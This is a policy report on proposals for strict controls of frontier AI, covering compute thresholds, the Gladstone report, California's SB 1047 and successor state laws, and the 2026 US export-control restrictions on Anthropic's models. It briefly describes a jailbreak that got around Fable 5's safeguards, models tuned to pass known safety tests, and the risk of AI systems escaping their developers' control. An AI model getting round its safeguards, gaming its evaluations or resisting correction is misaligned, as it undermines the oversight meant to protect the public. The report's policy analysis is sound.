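# How Experts and Industry Respond to Proposals for Strict Controls on Frontier AI

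## What counts as strict control of frontier AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. In late 2026 the leading examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each is a general-purpose model that can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on its own. Many researchers, campaigners and legislators, and some of the companies themselves, want binding rules for such models, but their proposals differ widely. One would require a company to publish its safety plan, while another would forbid it to train a larger model.

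Strict controls are binding rules that can stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a frontier model. A law that only requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents is a transparency law. Complying with it may be expensive, but officials cannot use it to stop or delay a model.

### Training, internal use and release

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington policy institute's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes weights as values that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network and so determine how an input becomes an output. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data a little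 better. A further stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

The developer then has a working model that nobody outside the company can reach. Its own staff can already use it to write code, run experiments or help design the next model. This internal use matters more than it once did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, developers use AI models to build more capable ones with less and less human work, and all of it can happen before any release.

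Developers release models in one of two ways. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner company. Users send it requests, and the company can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, tighten the safeguards or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training it to drop its safeguards. The developer cannot take an open-weight model back, because deleting the original does not delete the copies. People often call these models open source, but the term is loose because a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data private. Whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models is a separate dispute.

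Under the EU AI Act, duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it only in its own processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

### Five steps of rising strictness

The mildest step is disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep written governance frameworks and report safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Developers must usually report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The disclosure requirements apply throughout a model's life, but developers don't have to wait for permission at any stage. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 covers anyone who has started to train a frontier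 model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes development, storage and use as well as deployment.

Mandatory outside testing counts as strict control only if a company must wait for the result before releasing a model. According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 requires outside testing, whereas SB 53 only requires a company to disclose whether it used an outside assessor. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set a national standard for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Testing mostly happens between the end of training and release, though it can continue afterwards. A more intrusive version uses embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. They can also examine training and internal use, and Amodei compares them to the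 supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

A test has more force when an official can act on a bad result. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a government agency that can block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk, an idea he based on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder. This control applies when a model is released, or later if the agency can order its withdrawal.

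Powers to block a model vary in strength and scope. Under the weaker form, a developer may release a model unless an authority objects. Under licensing, the stronger form, the developer needs official approval before releasing a model or, in some versions, before training it. Some powers are narrow. A ban on publishing weights, for instance, would still let the developer sell the same model as a closed service. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, which wants binding federal standards, accepts that government should be able to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases, but only through a fair and clearly defined procedure.

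The fourth step limits a company's use of its own models to build their successors. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that would bar the largest developers from using a model to automate frontier AI research for a set time after its weights last changed. During that time, they could still test the model and sell it to customers. Such limits are meant to pace frontier development, which means slowing it deliberately without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement among his principles for legislation.

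Caps and bans on training apply earliest, before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments might build a "pause button" for AI, mentions 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling in such proposals, with closer scrutiny of any training run that crosses it. A hard cap would instead forbid those runs, and a ban would forbid all frontier training for a fixed period or until some condition is met.

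The ranking is rough. A waiting period of a few weeks ranks higher than an agency's power to hold up a release indefinitely, but it might delay a company less. With each step up the ranking, the government can intervene earlier, but it can know less about the model at that point.

### Why the rules count computation

Any of these rules must specify which models it covers. Ideally the law would name dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, and experts disagree about how to measure them in existing models. The amount of computation used in training is easier to work with because it is a single number that a developer can estimate in advance, and it is somewhat related to what the model will be able to do. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable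 models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability and cites its link with benchmark scores.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and California applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. These thresholds count total operations, which policy papers regularly confuse with operations per second, a measure of hardware speed.

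The usual estimate for a large language model needs only two facts about it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly four more.

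The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as an approximation that works for some large language models, and leave developers free to choose another method. As an illustration, the European Commission (2025) takes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

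That is a small model by current standards. The EU threshold is about 130 times its training compute, and the Californian threshold about 1,300 times. By the same calculation, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission estimates about 10²³ FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent in either direction.

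Adding up the computation used to train a model is easier than deciding what to include. The European guidelines include the computation that generates private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. They exclude failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the harder case of a model that keeps learning after release, where all the computation used to run it might count as training. Two states could decide this differently, so that the same model would be a frontier model in only one of them.

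### Why a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold that covers only a few exceptional models today will soon cover ordinary ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, while the threshold in the statute stays the same. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

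These projections vary widely, with Epoch AI's own scenarios for 2027 ranging from about 10 models to about 80. The count so far looks low even against the bottom of that range. In May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. But the true number may well be higher, because the database can only include models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and not every developer publishes the figure.

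The argument has already reached Congress. After a draft safety bill used the figure 10²⁵, the investor David Sacks asked in October 2026 whether that is still the frontier. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The same threshold also misses models it ought to catch, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of less training. One way is distillation, and another is to spend more computation when the model answers a question, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. OpenAI's o1 made this second approach prominent in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an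 illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference with computation at the time of use. None of the thresholds the paper reviews imposes any duty based on that computation.

This gap could be serious for the fourth step of control. The California waiting period would apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill, think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be available for research under a lag of several months. If so, a company could do its research with the smaller model without waiting.

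Some laws provide for thresholds becoming outdated. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model should not be classified that way. The Commission must also adjust the threshold as technology changes. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

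Others would replace the compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition based on capabilities, kept up to date by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing, whatever the size of any single model. They concede that nobody has found a better technical proxy than compute for the danger of a model. For now, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide whom to look at first, although it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

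### The risks and the parties

Three risks recur in the case for strict control. The first is cyberattack, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws could break into systems that whole countries depend on, or help a small group do so. The second is biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could guide people without expert training through making a dangerous pathogen. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei's call for mandatory tests also covers automated AI research, chiefly because it could bring on the other three sooner.

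The groups responding to these proposals have different stakes in them. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to obey the rules, and they also help write them. Open-model companies such as China's DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so they have the most to fear from any rule that assumes a developer can supervise or withdraw its model. Investors fund both the large laboratories and the startups that hope to challenge them, and some suspect regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they cover. Policy institutes compare laws and draft alternatives, and they range from advocates of binding standards to opponents of most new regulation. Safety researchers study how models misbehave and whether anyone could contain them, and many doubt that the milder steps are enough. Governments have to decide on the rules, and they want both the technology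 and protection from these risks. In the United States, they disagree about preemption, the question of whether a federal rule should override laws that states have already passed.

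## What happened to the strict proposals made before 2026?

In 2023, strict controls had support inside the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models that year. Two detailed American proposals followed in 2024, a plan written for the State Department and a bill in California. Neither became law, and the states that legislated afterwards imposed much lighter duties.

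### The Gladstone report

The US State Department commissioned the plan in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, it gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. Over thirteen months, the team spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organisations. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the interviewees included skeptics of AI risk, and that weapons experts from across the government had looked for flaws in the recommendations. The report came out in March 2024, with a notice that its views were not the State Department's.

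In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued that competition was pushing the leading laboratories to invest in capability at the expense of safety and security, and that ordinary policymaking might be too slow to respond. They wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards first. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with "rulemaking and licensing powers" over development and deployment. Congress would also establish civil and criminal liability, and could define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.

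The limits on training depend on what the authors call a breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. The regulator decides how much warning it wants and sets its thresholds to get it. The report's worked example aims for 18 months before anyone could match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, under worst-case assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds. The hardware needed to match it in that time would have to sustain:

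(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

About 900 Nvidia H100 chips can do that at half their peak speed. A regulator who wanted 18 months of warning would therefore have to track fairly small clusters, and even smaller ones as algorithms improved.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the resulting tiers in *On the Gladstone Report*. Supervision would begin at 10²³ FLOP. From 10²⁴, a developer would have to guard the weights, because the report called a leak "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". The report treated training from 10²⁵ as too dangerous to allow for now. GPT-4, which was already on sale, would have exceeded that limit, although TIME described the example cap as just above GPT-4. The agency could raise the cap as evidence of safety built up, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

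The authors also wanted the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail for violators. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told TIME that open source was generally very good for the world and that the team had looked for ways to avoid this recommendation. The team made it because release is irreversible and removing the safeguards is inexpensive. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* named Meta, which was about to release Llama 3, as a company the ban would hit. The authors did not consider safety tests a substitute for a ban, because a developer who knows the questions can tune a model to pass.

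Greg Allen, who directed AI research at CSIS, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training cap. Federal policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and other requirements, but had never used them to forbid a training run. Allen expected no change "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He also asked whether the open-source community would respond to the weights ban by moving to Europe, beyond the reach of US law.

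David Bader, who runs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was kinder to the report. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, he told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and he liked the report's practical proposals, especially those for securing the AI supply chain. But he doubted that any government could write and enforce such rules. Other critics attacked the evidence. The authors reported odds of between 4 and 20 percent that AI would have global and irreversible effects, and Gladstone later said it had put the question to only five to ten people. The authors also concede that there is no direct evidence on whether a future human-level system would behave dangerously or safely.

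The numerical thresholds drew the most specific criticism. Mowshowitz shared the worries behind the report and thought a system of tiers was the only sane design, but he considered these tiers far too low. He would have set the outright ban no lower than 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the report's 10²⁵, and warned that the report's figures would drive development overseas, mostly to friendly countries such as the UK. Edouard Harris replied that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He wrote that the field was moving too fast for a fixed figure, so the report showed how to calculate a threshold and left the choice to the regulator. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people will treat a published example as a proposal, so an author should pick numbers he would actually use. Mowshowitz seems right, since a cap left at 10²⁵ would have forbidden all of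 the roughly eighteen models that Epoch AI was tracking above that level in May 2026.

Congress passed none of the plan. NTIA's *Recommendations*, published in July 2024 by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended that the government keep the option. A year later, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

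### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was milder than the Gladstone plan and came much closer to becoming law. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covers versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. By Epoch AI's count, no model had passed 10²⁶ operations when the legislature voted.

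Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. It would also have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol. If there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. Such harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

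SB 1047 counts as a strict control because it would have barred dangerous releases, even though developers would have first judged the risk themselves and needed no approval to release a model. The attorney general could have sued developers, and could also have asked a court to stop them before any harm occurred.

Supporters stressed how little the bill required. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, in their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get an agency's permission before training. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, also backed the bill.

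Most of the industry opposed the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), from Wiener's own party, acknowledged the late amendments but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill was built.

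Open models were one of the main points of dispute. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would make developers wary of building on open models, since someone might switch those models off. The final text largely addressed this concern by limiting a full shutdown to models and copies that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would have had no duty to switch off copies on other people's machines. But the developer would still have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Anyone can make such changes to an open-weight model, so the developer would have had to judge the risk of versions it would never see. For a sufficiently dangerous model, that could have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights.

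Opponents also warned that companies would leave. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, and OpenAI said engineers and entrepreneurs would look for opportunities elsewhere. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill's definition of a developer supports this, since it doesn't mention location. A company could therefore have escaped the bill only by also giving up its Californian customers, which would have cost far more than moving an office. Wiener's argument is weaker for individual founders and researchers, who might still have preferred to work in another state, and because the bill was vetoed, nobody found out whether they or the companies would have left.

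### Anthropic's change of position and the veto

Anthropic had at first offered to support the bill only if it was amended. It mainly objected to a new Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued detailed guidance and enforced it before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this was too rigid for a field with few settled practices. In August 2024 the Assembly removed the division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.

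A week later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had asked for. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic thought the greatest benefit was making every large developer adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, since nothing at the time stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It also liked the link between liability and the quality of the protocol. It still worried about the state's power over auditors, court orders issued before any harm occurred, and short deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic added that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once best practices were better established.

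Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that it also ignored how people would use a model, so a large system would face stringent standards even for basic tasks. He wanted adaptable rules based on evidence. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

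SB 1047 was more adaptable than Newsom's veto message suggests. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the legislature had fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency did. Newsom was right on that point, but his criticism could equally have justified a broader bill, which was the opposite of what the companies wanted. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations".

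### The narrower laws

Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose a better basis for legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered lawmakers principles centered on transparency. It also favored outside testing and whistleblower protections. Wiener drafted a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026.

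All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The table compares some of their other provisions with SB 1047's, using the bill's text and CSIS's analysis.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audit or testing | Every year | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Required |
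| Duties for computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |

SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. They raised the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic from $500 million to $1 billion.

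RAISE lost more provisions as it was revised. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models in New York, required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. It would also have covered some cheaper models made by distillation, a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shown in January 2025 how capable such models could be. The final text includes none of these provisions.

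Illinois kept the outside audits and gave the auditors duties, and auditors could face penalties if they fail to report properly. CSIS warns that this could discourage the small, independent research groups that do much of this work today.

None of these laws resolves Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. SB 53's compute threshold and revenue test would exempt a small company with a dangerous model from most of the law. An early draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that provision. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it covered at least as narrow a range of models as SB 1047. It also required much less of developers, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than he acknowledged in his veto message.

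### Did the demanding bills fail because they were demanding?

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror company practice became law. The best evidence for this is how individual bills changed before passage, since SB 1047 and RAISE came from different states, governors and years. New York's legislators began with a ban on risky deployment and an audit requirement in RAISE, but dropped both before it became law. California's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. CSIS attributes these cuts largely to industry opposition, and thinks that SB 53, once signed, became a template for the changes to New York's bill.

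The part of SB 1047 that survived everywhere, the requirement for a safety protocol, matched what companies were already doing. Anthropic pointed out in its letter that it, Google and OpenAI all had similar safety frameworks by August 2024.

Still, SB 1047 is weak evidence that demanding bills cannot attract support. It passed both houses of the legislature in California, the most populous US state, and failed because the governor refused to sign it. Illinois is a partial exception to the finding, since it made outside audits compulsory after California and New York had backed down from doing so. The European Union is another, because its AI Act has a lower compute threshold than any of the state laws and covers a wider range of harms. But EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for computing providers, and experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters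 of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

The new laws copy companies' written policies, but they can still change what companies do, because companies did not always follow those policies. CSIS cites an assessment by the organization SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. In another, by the Future of Life Institute, only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities that could enable large-scale attacks. A legal duty to publish a framework and be truthful about it can improve on that, but it gives a state no power to stop a release.

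In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to do so. Mythos came close to the shock Allen had thought necessary to change federal policy. Within months the federal government was restricting new models without any new act of Congress. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, titled its analysis of this change *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

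## How did experts judge the US restrictions on new models in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, the federal government tested new models only when their developers agreed. By July it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back, and it had used an export law that nobody had previously applied to AI models. Few outside experts defended its methods. Some experts oppose any system of government approval for AI models, while others had wanted one for years but thought this was a bad version.

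### From Mythos to the June order

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. Outside testing supported its concern. According to Lawfare, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours. David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief AI adviser, initially played the model down and said Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem.

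Others in the administration were more worried. According to the advocacy group Encode, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said on television in early May that developers might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. On May 5, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these agreements were voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* pointed out that CAISI describes itself as the industry's main contact in government and does not claim to be an independent evaluator.

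President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, while some company executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly told him that the industry feared a voluntary review would become a de facto licensing system and help China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both work on AI law, considered the draft about as mild as a federal intervention could be. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when the next cyber threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

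Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, and the government published it three days later in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, would use a classified benchmark of cyber skills to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Officials had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

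Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic soon released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos with heavy safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

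The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version as Sacks told it. In his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

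Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much narrower jailbreak, which the company understood to amount to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic said that it, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a method that broadly unlocked its cyber abilities. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, since perfect resistance doesn't seem possible for any developer. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models.

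The government published no technical assessment, so outsiders could not judge how serious the jailbreak was. Better evidence might not have ended the argument, because a defender and an attacker can make the same request to find the flaws in a program, and the danger depends on what they do with the answer. In *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepted that there was a legitimate security concern but did not think it justified the response.

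On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems. The new Fable had tighter safeguards and routed more requests to weaker models.

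### Export control as an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the system, usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter. But it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

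The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found two novel steps in the Anthropic letter. Commerce treated a model as controlled technology and access to the model as an export. The second step is harder to defend because a person who uses Fable only sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to put remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

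The government could argue that access might give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, slowly and imperfectly, yet the export rules expressly exclude the finished program from their definition of a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should be enough to make it controlled when the same possibility is not enough for a program.

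Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build a regulated hacking tool. But he was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs, which makes his theory harder to apply. Commerce had also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but found no precedent for such a broad restriction.

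One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The government can gain considerable power from even a weak legal claim, because a company must normally obey while the case continues, and a newer model may replace the disputed one before a court decides.

### How a voluntary scheme works as a license

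OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* put the number at about 20 organizations and noted that there was no public list and no way to apply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news", and the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

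The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. This is formally correct, since OpenAI did not need a license and the June order did not oblige it to do anything. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, suggested to Congress why a company would cooperate anyway. If developers do not follow the route in the order, he said, they now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) also reported his explanation that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

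A developer can therefore refuse a review without breaking the law, but it risks a letter that could force its product off the market the same evening. Waiting two weeks for officials' approval costs much less. This is why the Center for American Progress describes the scheme as voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote its analysis, concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system and bases his argument on the steps' combined effect.

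The evidence for that combination is good, although it comes from only two companies, and OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The June order probably did not cause the crackdown. Its review process did not yet exist on June 12, so Anthropic could not have gone through it. Mowshowitz argued in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* that the White House would have acted the same way without the order, because officials had only just realized what the models could do.

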